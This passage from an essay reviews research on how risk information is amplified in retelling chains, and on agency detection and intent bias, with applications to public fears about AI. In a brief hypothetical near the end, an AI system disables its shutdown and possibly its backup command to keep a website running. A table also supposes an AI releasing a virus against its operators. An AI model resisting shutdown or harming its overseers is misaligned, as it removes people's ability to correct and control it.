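People gave these ratings individually, whereas *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework for what happens when information about a hazard passes through a society. It called scientists, news media, campaign groups, public agencies and circles of friends "amplification stations". Each takes in part of the information, strengthens or weakens it, and passes it on. People's reactions then have further effects. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, but it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more public opposition. The same process can also make a danger seem smaller, as Kasperson and colleagues thought it had with smoking and with radon gas in homes. They expected a small accident in a poorly understood system, such as a reactor or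 a genetics laboratory, to cause more alarm than a deadly train crash, because people may take it as a sign of worse to come. They also listed whether someone can be blamed as one of several influences on an accident's wider consequences. Because the framework allows for both amplification and its opposite, it is better at describing reactions afterwards than at predicting them, and the paper itself called it "fledgling".

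### Triclosan over ten conversations

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) tested part of this framework in the laboratory. The first person in each of 15 chains read six articles about triclosan, all from the first page of Google results, and then discussed the chemical with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person discussed it with a third, and so on, up to ten people. Participants talked freely and could add opinions and anecdotes, so these chains were more like ordinary conversation than chains in which people type a summary.

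Most of the content disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second link and 3 reached the last, all of them distorted. Later speakers added 7 more, and 2 of those survived. The chains also became less alike. One came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage. On average, 53 percent of the content in one chain was missing from any other given chain at the first link, rising to 87 percent at the tenth.

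Both negative and positive statements about triclosan became rarer along the chain, but the positive ones did so faster. Two coders marked each sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, the tenth conversation had about 24 percent as many negative statements as the first and only 11 percent as many positive ones.

Speakers also adjusted the message to their own views. Those who thought the chemical more dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and keep or add worrying ones, while calmer people tended to do the reverse, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners, in turn, moved towards the message they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with a simple rule:

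new judgement = old judgement + *s* × (share of negative statements − old judgement)

Judgements run from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous). The share counts only negative and positive statements. The influence factor *s* was about 0.45. If someone starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80 percent negative, their judgement rises to 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 0.58.

In simulations of longer chains, each listener updates by the rule and then passes on a slightly altered message. The changes tend to match the listener's own judgement. A message with ten positive and ten negative statements soon becomes alarming if everyone in the chain starts out worried, and becomes reassuring if everyone starts out calm. After 50 steps, nearly every message is extreme in one direction or the other. Even when both the message and the people are neutral, a few chance changes early on can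 push the whole chain in one direction.

The simulation therefore amplifies whatever leaning a group already has, whether or not it is towards fear. Participants in the real experiment leaned towards worry beforehand, at an average of 0.65. Moussaïd and colleagues inferred this from questions about chemicals in food and cosmetics, because hardly anyone had heard of triclosan. If films have left people expecting hostile machines, the message of a sober article about AI might likewise become alarming after several conversations. People who think of AI as a handy office tool would make the message more reassuring.

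The view of a person at the end of such a simulated chain depends on the group's prior leaning and hardly at all on the original article. A debunking argument depends on this kind of insensitivity to evidence. But the simulated group gets its evidence only once, while real people keep coming across new reports. Later researchers who reused the articles also found that 81 percent of the positive and negative statements in them were negative, so the experiment couldn't show whether conversation makes a balanced account alarming.

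### Balanced articles about nuclear power

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) placed 154 online participants in chains, where each person wrote a message for the next. Each chain began with balanced articles. Seven chains covered nuclear energy, which participants dreaded more, and seven covered food additives. The articles on the two topics matched in length, reading time and density of positive and negative statements.

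The first five people in each chain formed a single line, which then split into two branches of three. In one branch, the sixth person read only the fifth person's message, while in the other, the sixth person also read the original articles. This tested whether reading a balanced source reverses the changes that retelling has made to the message.

For each message, Jagiello and Hills calculated the proportion of negative statements:

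negativity = negative statements ÷ (negative statements + positive statements)

A message's score is the percentage of negative statements among its positive and negative ones, ignoring neutral sentences, so six negative statements and two positive ones score 75 percent. The average across all positions was 74 percent for nuclear energy, the dreaded topic, and 65 percent for food additives, the milder one. If a balanced account scores 50 percent, people shifted nuclear energy by 24 points and food additives by 15. Since most of the shift also occurred with food additives, dread can explain only the remaining nine points.

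Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food chains, which Jagiello and Hills take to mean that messages about dreaded topics turn negative faster. There is reasonable evidence that people write more negatively about the dreaded topic, but the evidence that its negativity grows faster is weak. The direct test of that difference was not statistically significant, and a rise that is detectable in one set of seven chains but not in another doesn't show that the two sets behave differently. Participants' own ratings of the danger rose by about 13 points out of 100 on average, and the rise was no larger for nuclear energy than for food additives.

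Over both topics, the sixth person distorted 20 percent of statements after seeing the articles again, compared with 61 percent without them, but also added more new material. In the nuclear chains, the messages of those who saw the articles were still more negative than the messages at the start, and not clearly less negative than the messages of those who didn't see them. Perhaps the fifth person's message influenced which parts of the articles they took seriously. With only seven people in each group, though, the test could easily have missed a modest reduction in negativity.

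People who said they knew more about their topic changed their ratings less, for both nuclear energy and food additives. They also wrote less negative messages, although this effect was not significant for nuclear energy alone. Having read one book or more than five articles on the subject counted as "moderate" knowledge. For AI, this suggests that people who have read a little about the technology will be harder to alarm with one grim message. But Jagiello and Hills did not assign people different levels of knowledge, and those who read about nuclear physics may be calmer about it for other reasons.

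Jagiello and Hills recruited people around the universities of Warwick and Luxembourg, with an average age of about 23, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about the public. A bigger problem is that they used only one topic for each level of dread. The nuclear articles described the forest that died around Chernobyl and the lumps that doctors found on the thyroids of children in Fukushima, while the food articles included a careful discussion of additives and cancer. Texts with the same number of negative statements can differ greatly in vividness, and the scoring doesn't correct for this. "Remember Chernobyl?" and a remark that Germany is reducing its nuclear production each count as one negative statement. Participants had also heard about both topics long before the experiment, so some of the negative material may have come from years of earlier conversation. Jagiello and Hills suggest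 using invented hazards next time, which would avoid this problem.

### Stress and false reassurance

In other experiments, people became less alarmed or spread reassurance instead of warnings. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020), 141 participants read the same triclosan articles and wrote a message to another person. Beforehand, about half had to present themselves as job candidates and do mental arithmetic in front of two stony-faced interviewers in white coats. The stressed group's concern rose by 11 points out of 100, compared with 23 for the others. Under the rule from the earlier triclosan study, this corresponds to an influence factor of 0.23 for the stressed group and 0.43 for the others. The stressed group also wrote milder messages, in which 37 percent of statements were negative, compared with 43 percent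 for the others.

The stress in this experiment came from a task unrelated to triclosan. Popovic and colleagues point out that people might pay more attention to bad news if the risk itself caused the stress, as in an epidemic. People who reported more stress when asked about triclosan were also more concerned about it, whereas going through the stressful task had a different association. A listener frightened by a story about rogue AI may therefore behave quite differently from one who has just had a bad day at work.

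The experiment also covers only one step in a chain of retellings, and the balance of negative and positive statements hardly changed in that step. If we leave out neutral statements, as Jagiello and Hills did, we can estimate from the unstressed group's averages that its messages were about 77 percent negative, slightly less than the articles. A single retelling can thus leave people more worried without making the message more one-sided than its source.

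Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020), in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, found that reassurance spread faster than warnings. They placed 2,480 people in 108 online groups for a 75-second game. Each player had two dollars, which they would lose if a disaster struck, but could pay one dollar to leave at any time. One player in each group knew whether the disaster was coming. Players could press a "Safe" or "Danger" button to signal to their four neighbours in the network. Surviving players earned a little extra for every other player who made the right choice.

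"Safe" signals spread faster than "Danger" signals, even when the reassurance was false and the warnings were true. When a disaster was coming, people in networks were no more likely to escape than people playing alone, and in most of the networks they were less likely to. Players did heed warnings, and a single "Danger" signal affected a neighbour more than a single "Safe" signal did. But players who had heard nothing were more inclined to send reassurance, and some explained afterwards that they took the lack of news as a good sign.

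People who heeded a warning in this game had to give up half their money, whereas a participant who decides that triclosan is dangerous gives up nothing. That difference may matter for AI. A listener can agree that a rogue machine would be terrible without giving up much, but a manager who accepts that her firm is handing too many decisions to software may have to give up a system that saves money. She could therefore prefer reassurance to the warning about her firm, even if that warning were as memorable as the one about the rogue machine. The game did not test this, and heeding the warning about a rogue machine can also require a sacrifice, as it would for an official who has to decide whether to delay a powerful new model.

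People made better decisions when they played repeatedly. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (Shirado, 2022) reports a similar experiment with 2,786 people, most of whom played four rounds. In the first round, false reassurance again dominated, and only about a fifth of players escaped a coming disaster. By the fourth, accurate signals were reaching more people than inaccurate ones. Evacuation in disasters had risen by 47 percentage points where players could change whom they followed between rounds, compared with 22 points among people playing alone. Players could learn because they found out after each round whether the disaster had happened. People may get this kind of feedback about scams or job losses, but not about a catastrophe that has never happened.

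### Dread is not the same as a villain

The chains about nuclear energy and food additives compare two dangers that normally involve no intent to harm, so such intent does not explain why the nuclear messages were more negative. If people talk about rogue AI more negatively than about biased software, dread alone could therefore be the reason, with no added effect from the machine's hostility. The following table separates dread from hostility.

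| | With a villain | Without a villain |
|---|---|---|
| More dread | An AI system releases a virus to get rid of its operators | AI for tracking missiles and submarines pushes two states into nuclear war |
| Less dread | Criminals use AI to imitate a relative's voice | Hiring software disadvantages some applicants |

The placements are guesses, since nobody in these studies rated AI threats. The virus and the hiring software differ both in dread and in whether there is a villain, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference matters. Comparing the virus with the accidental nuclear war would come much closer to isolating the effect of a villain.

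Gradual loss of human influence is harder to place because it is involuntary, unfamiliar and might be impossible to control, but it is also slow and need not kill anyone. Those last two traits alone probably make it arouse less dread than rogue AI, so dread could explain a difference in how people react to the two.

A villain may also have its effect partly through dread. An enemy that plans ahead and resists being switched off seems harder to control than a faulty machine, so people might dread it more. If so, comparing only stories that arouse equal dread would miss some of the villain's influence. An experiment that adds a villain to an otherwise identical story should therefore measure dread as well as belief.

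## Moving shapes and ambiguous accidents: when people see an agent or an intention

Listeners sometimes find a villain in a story that doesn't clearly contain one. In the chain experiment about the old woman's bag, retelling tended to turn a man who might have been helping her into a thief. If this happens often, an account of a structural threat could gain a culprit as people retell it, and might then spread as well as the tale of the virus. Psychologists have studied two tendencies that could produce this effect. One is agency detection, which means perceiving an agent behind an event or a movement, rightly or wrongly, as when someone mistakes a creaking floorboard for a burglar. The other is the proposed intentionality bias, which might lead someone to assume that a flatmate broke a vase on purpose.

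### A triangle with a bad temper

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, used cardboard cut-outs to make a film about two and a half minutes long. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. The large triangle comes out and hits the small one until the small one stops moving. The large triangle then follows the disc into the rectangle and moves after it from corner to corner. The small triangle opens the door, the disc gets out, and the large triangle chases them twice around the rectangle. After the small triangle and the disc leave the screen, the large triangle hits the rectangle's walls until they break.

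Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to 34 students, all women, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The others wrote about living beings, usually people but twice birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

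A second group of 36 students answered a questionnaire. When asked what kind of person the big triangle was, 35 of them used words such as "aggressive", "mean", "bully" or "villain". The first group's free descriptions are better evidence that viewers see agents without prompting, because Heider and Simmel told the second group to interpret the shapes as people and also asked them why the triangles fought.

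The film also had a clear plot. Heider and Simmel had planned a fight, a chase and an escape, and the viewers recognised them. When 44 other students saw the film in reverse, all but two still described human actions, but they disagreed much more about the plot. One viewer saw the large triangle as a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill. Another saw it as a man troubled by Evil, which the small triangle represented. Reversing the movements changed who viewers thought the villain was, so they seem to have identified the villain from the movements.

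People can call a triangle a bully without believing that triangles have tempers, and one student was clearly joking when writing about lovers in the two-dimensional world. But seeing agents in moving shapes can also affect how well people perform a task. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* (Fields, 2014) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which V-shaped figures moved in ways that viewers could not help seeing as hostile. This impression made the viewers worse at keeping track of several moving objects.

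Infants also respond to movement of this kind. In an experiment by Csibra that Fields describes, babies of six and a half months watched a plain, faceless rectangular block travel around an obstacle to a target. If they had seen it use two equally good routes, they looked longer when it later made a pointless detour, as though they expected it to be efficient. Their response depended on the block reaching the same end by different means, which is a fairly sensible test for whether something has a goal.

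### When a false alarm is cheap

In the 1990s the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed that humans have an innate tendency to see human qualities in the world, and that religion grew out of it. The psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed that people have a specialised mental mechanism for spotting agents, known as the hyperactive (or hypersensitive) agency detection device, which errs on the side of finding them. On this hypothesis, our ancestors were safer if they took a rustle in the grass for a predator, even though it was usually the wind. The hypothesis also holds that some of these false alarms felt like the presence of someone invisible, which made spirits and gods easier to believe in.

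The argument depends on the costs of two kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the rustle comes from a predator, *M* the cost of ignoring a real predator, and *F* the cost of running away. Running costs *F* whatever is in the grass, while staying costs *M* with probability *p*. If running always works, it is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > *F*

Suppose running from a rustle takes 1 unit of effort and ignoring a predator does harm equal to 200 units. Running is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a predator is above 1 in 200. If predators cause 2 percent of rustles, an animal that runs from a hundred rustles uses 100 units, while one that always stays loses 400 on average. The animal that runs does much better, although 98 percent of its alarms are false. But if running took 10 units, it would be worthwhile only above 5 percent, so at 2 percent the animal should stay.

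The inequality does not require an agent. The predator could be a falling rock, or the poisonous plant from Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete's argument about warnings. To explain why a detector would favour agents, one has to add that agents were an especially important influence on our ancestors' survival. Fields describes a common version of this claim, the "social brain" hypothesis that other humans, friendly or hostile, largely made up the environment in which humans evolved.

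The inequality also covers only when an animal should run, not what it should believe. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Natural selection could likewise have produced creatures that flee at the slightest sound without concluding that a predator is there. The religious hypothesis therefore also has to explain how alarm leads to belief, and so would an explanation of why people believe in rogue AI.

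If people did take that step, the debunker's argument would be stronger. A detector that is wrong 98 times in 100 is a poor guide to what is in the grass, even if it helps people stay alive. In Kahane's terms it would be off-track, and a belief in hostile machines based only on it would be unjustified.

### Faces and houses at a paranormal fair

Direct evidence for such a detector is weak, and Szymanek (2024) calls the experimental results inconclusive. Some earlier studies showed people noisy images and asked whether the images contained something, such as a face. When there was nothing there, believers in the paranormal said yes more often than sceptics. They may be prone to see agents, or they may just say yes more readily.

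van Elk (2015), in *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs*, removed this ambiguity by making people choose between an agent and an object. At two paranormal fairs in Dutch sports halls, 55 visitors looked at 240 pictures on a laptop and pressed one key for a face and another for a house. Visual noise obscured between 40 and 70 percent of each picture. If believers have an overactive agency detector, they should mistake houses for faces more often than they mistake faces for houses.

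The 29 visitors with stronger paranormal beliefs were about equally accurate with faces and houses at every level of noise. The 26 sceptics were biased towards houses and often failed to recognise faces in the noisier pictures. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the groups was reliable only at the highest level of noise. The sceptics also had more education, but paranormal belief still predicted accuracy with the noisiest faces when van Elk controlled for education, age and gender.

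The visitors as a whole showed no lean towards seeing agents either. They classified 79 percent of the houses and 70 percent of the faces correctly, so if they answered every time, they chose "house" in about 55 percent of trials. This matters because a defender of the hypothesis could argue that everyone has the detector, so believers need not differ from sceptics. However, houses may be easier to make out through noise, and people looking at a laptop in a busy sports hall had no reason to fear an attack. The experiment therefore counts much more against a detector that favours agents everywhere than against one that becomes active when people are alone and frightened.

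Van Leeuwen and van Elk (2019), in *Seeking the supernatural*, give agency detection a smaller role. They distinguish general religious beliefs, such as that God exists, from personal ones, such as that God appeared to me last night. In their model, people get general beliefs mostly from the surrounding culture. They then seek out situations that give them a feeling of contact with an agent, and these experiences help them form personal beliefs. Shtulman, in the commentary *Do religious experiences shape religious beliefs or religious concepts?*, explains that agency detection in the model helps turn an idea somebody has learned into one they fully accept, and is no longer the source of religious ideas.

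Szymanek also describes an alternative that Marc Andersen proposed in 2019, based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they turn out wrong. A dark cellar provides little sensory input to correct a strong expectation, so a person who expects a ghost may sense one where someone without that expectation would hear the boiler. This explanation doesn't require a built-in preference for agents.

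If either account is right, stories matter more, because they supply the ideas and expectations that shape ambiguous experiences. A person who knows rogue AI from films might take a chatbot's sinister reply as a sign of a hostile mind, while a person who thinks of AI as office software might take the same reply as a bug. Films alone may not have convinced the first person that AI could be hostile, but they could make the chatbot's reply seem like evidence of it. Neither account was developed for machines, though, and a chatbot gives its users much more information than a dark cellar does.

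### On purpose or by accident

To see a villain, people must see both an agent and an intention to do harm. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, argued that people at first judge every action to be intentional and need extra thought to conclude otherwise. In her first study, participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and decided whether the act was deliberate or accidental. Those who had to answer quickly chose "deliberate" more often. In the second study, participants described what they imagined as they read, without a reminder that the act could be an accident. They gave even more intentional readings, including for acts that are typically accidental, such as breaking a vase.

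In her third study, which tested memory, one group judged whether each of 12 acts was intentional, and another judged whether it was pleasant. The first group later remembered more of the unintentional acts. Rosset suggests that people have to override their first impression to call something an accident, and that this extra work makes it easier to recall. This complicates the claim that villains make stories memorable. If Rosset is right, the effort of working out that nobody intended a disaster may help a listener remember it.

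Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), however, found in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* that participants were no more likely to call ambiguous acts intentional when they had to hurry. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional acts than to intentional ones, whereas Rosset's theory implies that recognising an accident takes longer. Both results cast doubt on the idea that people first assume intention and then correct themselves, but they don't account for the findings of Rosset's second study, in which nobody had to hurry.

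Even there, "bias" may be the wrong word. If a friend tells you that a woman kicked her dog, you will probably assume that she meant to, because people would normally say that she tripped over it if she hadn't. The woman is also imaginary, so the reader can't be wrong about what she intended. A headline like "AI system deletes company's records" invites the same inference, but about a real event, where it could be wrong because the system may have followed a badly worded instruction.

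### Who sees a plot

Conspiracy theories explain events as the work of people who planned them. Brotherton and French (2015), in *Intention Seekers*, tested whether people who tend to read ambiguous acts as deliberate also believe more in conspiracies. They measured conspiracy belief with a questionnaire about general suspicions, such as that someone is suppressing new technology that would harm existing industries. They measured intentionality bias with the 12 most ambiguous of Rosset's sentences. Participants described what each sentence brought to mind, then marked the act as "on purpose" or "by accident".

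| Study | People analysed | What predicted conspiracy belief | Size of the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 students | Seeing human qualities in animals and objects | *r* = 0.39 |
| 2 | 86 students | Reading ambiguous acts as deliberate | *r* = 0.22 |
| 3 | 86 students | Both, in one model | *β* = 0.62 for human qualities, 0.19 for deliberate acts |

A correlation of 0.22 means that differences in one measure account for about 5 percent of the differences in the other. Some answers in the sentence task also contradicted what participants had imagined. One participant pictured a man with a petrol can outside a burning building, "laughing maniacally", but marked the fire as an accident. Brotherton and French dropped answers like this from the second study and let participants say they were unsure in the third. The association was similarly weak both times, which suggests that it is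 real but small.

Seeing human qualities in things was the stronger predictor. Participants rated, for example, how far a television set experiences emotions. Brotherton and French had expected this trait to reflect the same underlying tendency as reading acts as deliberate, but the two were unrelated in the third study (*r* = −0.10). So a person who treats a chatbot as a human being is not necessarily quick to suspect that an accident was deliberate. They did not ask about AI. If the same holds for fears about AI, seeing human qualities in things might matter more for believing that a machine holds a grudge, and reading acts as deliberate might matter more for believing that a company caused an accident on purpose.

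Their studies are correlational, and they point out that the influence could run the other way. Someone who already believes hidden groups run the world may see intention even in a sentence about a dog.

Brotherton and French also cite a study by Imhoff and Bruder on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. People with stronger conspiracy beliefs were more likely to blame the disaster on intentional misconduct than on chance. People could similarly add villains to structural accounts of AI. "Thousands of firms are automating jobs because their competitors do" may become "a few billionaires are planning to make us all redundant". The danger would then get attention, but people might demand the wrong remedy, because removing the billionaires would leave the competition in place.

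### The same loss, made worse by intent

Intention also affects how large a harm seems. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske of Princeton University had 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. In one version the investment was a mistake, and in the other he had made a bad investment on purpose so that the employees would work harder for future profits. The loss was the same in both, but people who read the second version rated the harm 39 percent higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

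Such a rating could include some disapproval of the executive, so in another experiment Ames and Fiske asked people to estimate a sum of money. Fifty-five people read about a town with a water shortage and then briefly saw a list of its losses, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, which totaled $2,862. People who thought nobody had intended the shortage estimated $2,753 on average, while those who thought a man had deliberately diverted the water estimated $5,120.

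This comes close to the comparison needed to test the claim about villains, in which the harm is the same but only one version has a culprit. Readers might reasonably fear that a culprit will strike again, but that wouldn't justify getting a sum wrong. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that people still overestimated when Ames and Fiske offered them money for accuracy, and when they had a separate space for the damages they would impose as punishment.

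The Association for Psychological Science's summary says the comparison group read about a drought, but Scientific American's says the group read about a man who diverted the river by accident. Only intention could explain the difference if the group read about an accident, but the presence of a person could also contribute if the group read about a drought. The experiment about the executive supports intention as the explanation, since he appears in both versions.

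Ames and Fiske attribute the effect to a wish to blame. People who are angry with someone build a case against him, and a larger loss makes the case stronger. In their analysis, this motive statistically accounted for the whole effect. In a later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, they argued that psychologists usually infer the motive from other judgements, and introduced direct measures of it adapted from animal research.

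Professional experience does not seem to remove the effect. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared judges and attorneys with people who had no legal training. All three groups rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the two sets covered an equivalent range of harm. The judges and attorneys rated accidental harms as less severe than the untrained group did but rated intentional harms about the same, so the gap was wider among the professionals. This is a reason not to assume that officials, who also judge harms for a living, will correct for a villain's influence. But participants were asked how harmful the person's action was, and blame can influence that answer more easily than it can influence a total of listed losses.

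If people judge a danger by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, exaggerating the size distorts their judgment as much as exaggerating the probability. The estimates in the water experiment differed by a factor of almost 1.9. If the same factor applied to AI, a fraud by criminals using AI would seem about as serious as a faulty benefits system that cost its victims the same amount and was almost twice as likely. People have less room to exaggerate the harm of human extinction, since everyone dies whether or not the machine intended it. The effect should therefore be easier to find in people's reactions to fraud and faulty software than in their reactions to extinction.

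None of these experiments measured credibility, since participants learned that the harm had happened and judged only its size. Ames and Fiske suggest that overestimating intentional harm could lead governments to spend too much on intentional threats, but they did not test budget decisions.

### When the shape answers back

A cardboard triangle has no goals, so anyone who believed it was angry would be mistaken. But an AI system can hold a conversation, break a task into steps and try another method when the first one fails. Csibra's infants responded to something close to that last ability in the block. If a system pursues a target by whichever route is open, people who see a goal in it are at least partly right.

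Taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Bortolotti (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, gives the example of an online chess game against an unidentified player. We can predict the opponent's moves just by assuming it wants to win. The prediction works just as well if the opponent turns out to be a program, whether or not the program has feelings about losing.

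People can therefore be right about one part of an AI story and wrong about another. For example, a system told to keep a website running might disable the shutdown command when an engineer tries to shut the system down for maintenance. An observer who says the system did this to keep the website running may have the best available explanation. An observer who adds that the system resents the engineer has gone beyond the evidence. An observer who insists that a mere program cannot try to do anything may fail to check whether the system has also disabled the backup command.

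This weakens a debunking argument that relies on agency detection, because the argument works only if people would see an agent whether or not one was there. That may be true when people react to a friendly tone or the word "I", which a system can produce whatever its goals are. It is much less true when they react to a system that repeatedly finds a way around obstacles, because a system without anything like a goal would be unlikely to do that.

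## Terrorism and climate change: dangers with and without a culprit

If intended harms seem larger than accidents, people may also neglect dangers that nobody intends. Climate change, the usual example, is a structural threat because it comes from billions of ordinary decisions to drive, heat homes and build things, whereas a terrorist attack always has a culprit.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert compared the two in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), a blog post that reprints his essay for the Los Angeles Times. He asked why the US government was spending billions of dollars a year to prevent terrorism and almost nothing to prevent global warming, which he thought the likelier disaster. His answer was that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and warming lacks:

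- Somebody intends the harm. Global warming, in Gilbert's phrase, "lacks a mustache".
- The threat offends moral feelings, as insults and disgusting acts do.
- The danger is immediate.
- The change is abrupt enough for people to notice.

On intent, Gilbert pointed out that people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody in a normal year, than about influenza, which kills 250,000 to 500,000. He also guessed that few people would remember the date if lightning had made two planes crash into a New York skyscraper. He didn't test this guess, and people do remember some accidents, such as the Titanic hitting an iceberg in 1912.

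In their 2012 article *Climate Change and Moral Judgement*, Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff gave six reasons why climate change doesn't register as a moral problem. Only one was that people condemn unintended harm less than deliberate harm. The others were that the problem is abstract, that guilt makes people defensive, that uncertainty encourages wishful thinking, that political groups have different moral priorities, and that the victims seem far away in time and space.

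### Separating intent from everything else

Terrorism and climate change differ in all four of Gilbert's features, so comparing them can't show how much any one feature matters. They also differ in ways he didn't list. For example, hardly anyone benefits from terrorism, while most people in rich countries benefit from burning fossil fuels and would have to change something to stop. Adding two other dangers to the comparison helps a little.

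| Danger | Does somebody intend it? | Is it near? | Is it sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of the ozone layer | No | Partly | No |
| Climate change | No | Partly | No |

Covid-19 got attention without needing a villain. In 2020 governments closed schools and borders, and the disease dominated the news for months. Some people blamed a deliberate plot, but most took the disease seriously without believing in one. Evidently a danger that is near, sudden and deadly doesn't need a culprit to get attention. It is harder to say whether a slow and distant danger needs one, and the ozone layer is a more useful case for answering that.

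### Extra deaths on American roads

Fear of terrorism can itself lead to deaths. Gigerenzer (2006) proposed in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 many Americans drove instead of flying, and that some of them died in crashes as a result.

Air travel fell by between 12 and 20 percent in each of the last three months of 2001 compared with a year earlier. Before the attacks, Americans had been driving 0.9 percent more than in the previous year. That increase rose to about 3 percent for the 12 months after the attacks, then dropped to 0.5 percent. The change was greatest on rural interstate highways, where people do much of their long-distance driving.

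To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000. He added nine a month, because 2001 had been slightly worse than average even before September. Over the 12 months from October 2001, the country had 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives

1,505 × 1.06 ≈ 1,595 deaths

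That is about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. Gigerenzer stressed that the figure was an estimate and that a study of this kind can't rule out every other explanation.

Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, reanalysed the first three months after the attacks and found no significant national increase in driving or in road deaths. One reason, according to Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, is that driving in the United States had grown by an average of 2.9 percent a year since 1970, so an increase of about that size after the attacks was normal. Su and colleagues did find more road deaths in the Northeast, and more fatal accidents there involving alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress had made people near the attacks drive worse. If so, fear still led to deaths,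 but not by making people drive instead of taking a safer flight.

Gigerenzer and a colleague replied with figures for each state, which Ayton and colleagues also summarise. Monthly driving per inhabitant had risen by an average of 27 miles, compared with 10 miles in the same months of earlier years. It rose most in states with many highways and cars, and road deaths rose where driving did, not especially near New York. This makes the original explanation plausible again, although new security checks may also have put people off flying. Estimates of the additional road deaths range from no reliable national increase to as many as 2,300.

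The consequences were different in Europe. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they also drove less, and road deaths fell. Ayton and colleagues found that in the months after the London bombings of 2005, which killed 52 people, Londoners made 7 percent fewer underground journeys than expected and 11 percent more bicycle journeys. Cyclists had 214 more casualties than expected, mostly injuries, while car casualties did not rise.

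Unlike most fears of AI, the fear of flying can be checked against known death rates. Gigerenzer notes that driving 12 miles is about as likely to kill someone as taking a nonstop flight. Driving 300 miles is therefore about 25 times as dangerous as flying the same distance, so terrorists would have had to make flying about 25 times riskier before driving became safer. People who switched to driving for safety probably made a mistake, though nobody knew at the time how many attacks would follow.

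But the villain may not explain the mistake. Gigerenzer attributes it to dread of rare events that kill many people at once. He considers three explanations for this dread, none of which requires a culprit: an evolved wariness of losing much of one's group at once, poor information about risk, and a lack of control. He contrasts the attacks with preventable errors in American hospitals, which killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year without making many patients avoid hospitals. The errors had no villain, but they also killed people one at a time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the villain's influence. A better test would be to look at driving after two accidental air disasters of similar size.

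### The same harm from people and from nature

In *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) report four experiments that held the harm constant and changed only its cause. People judged the same outcome, such as a given number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it. In the statistical analysis, the feelings the situation aroused fully accounted for the difference.

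This result is often taken to support Gilbert's argument, but it can also count against it. Nobody has to intend an oil spill. If a human cause is enough to make a harm seem worse, climate change should benefit too, at least among people who accept that humans are causing it. After the hurricanes of 2017, people who thought so did judge the storms' consequences to be worse than did people who believed that climate change was natural. (The two groups probably also differed in their politics.)

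Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, asked 185 people, mostly students, to compare ten pairs of equally severe misfortunes. In every pair, more people preferred the natural version. For example, 86 preferred an electrical burn from lightning, 28 preferred one from a power line, and the rest had no preference. Only one pair, a stabbing and a dog bite, had an obvious attacker, and 63 percent preferred the dog bite. Malice evidently wasn't necessary for a strong preference, since 72 percent preferred a rash from poison ivy to one from formaldehyde, and 74 percent preferred sunburn from a beach to sunburn from a tanning bed.

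A second group rated how responsible someone else was for each misfortune. Across the ten pairs, these ratings correlated only weakly with the preferences (0.17), though ten pairs are too few to be conclusive. People may simply think well of nature. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* proposes that people who idealise nature are more lenient towards natural hazards and harsher on man-made ones.

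Two other experiments compared terrorism with accidents and got different results for how much a terrorist's involvement strengthens people's reactions. In *Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike*, students in San Diego County considered various disasters at a local theme park. Their reactions depended most on whether terrorists were responsible and how people were hurt. The number of casualties made little difference after accounting for such factors.

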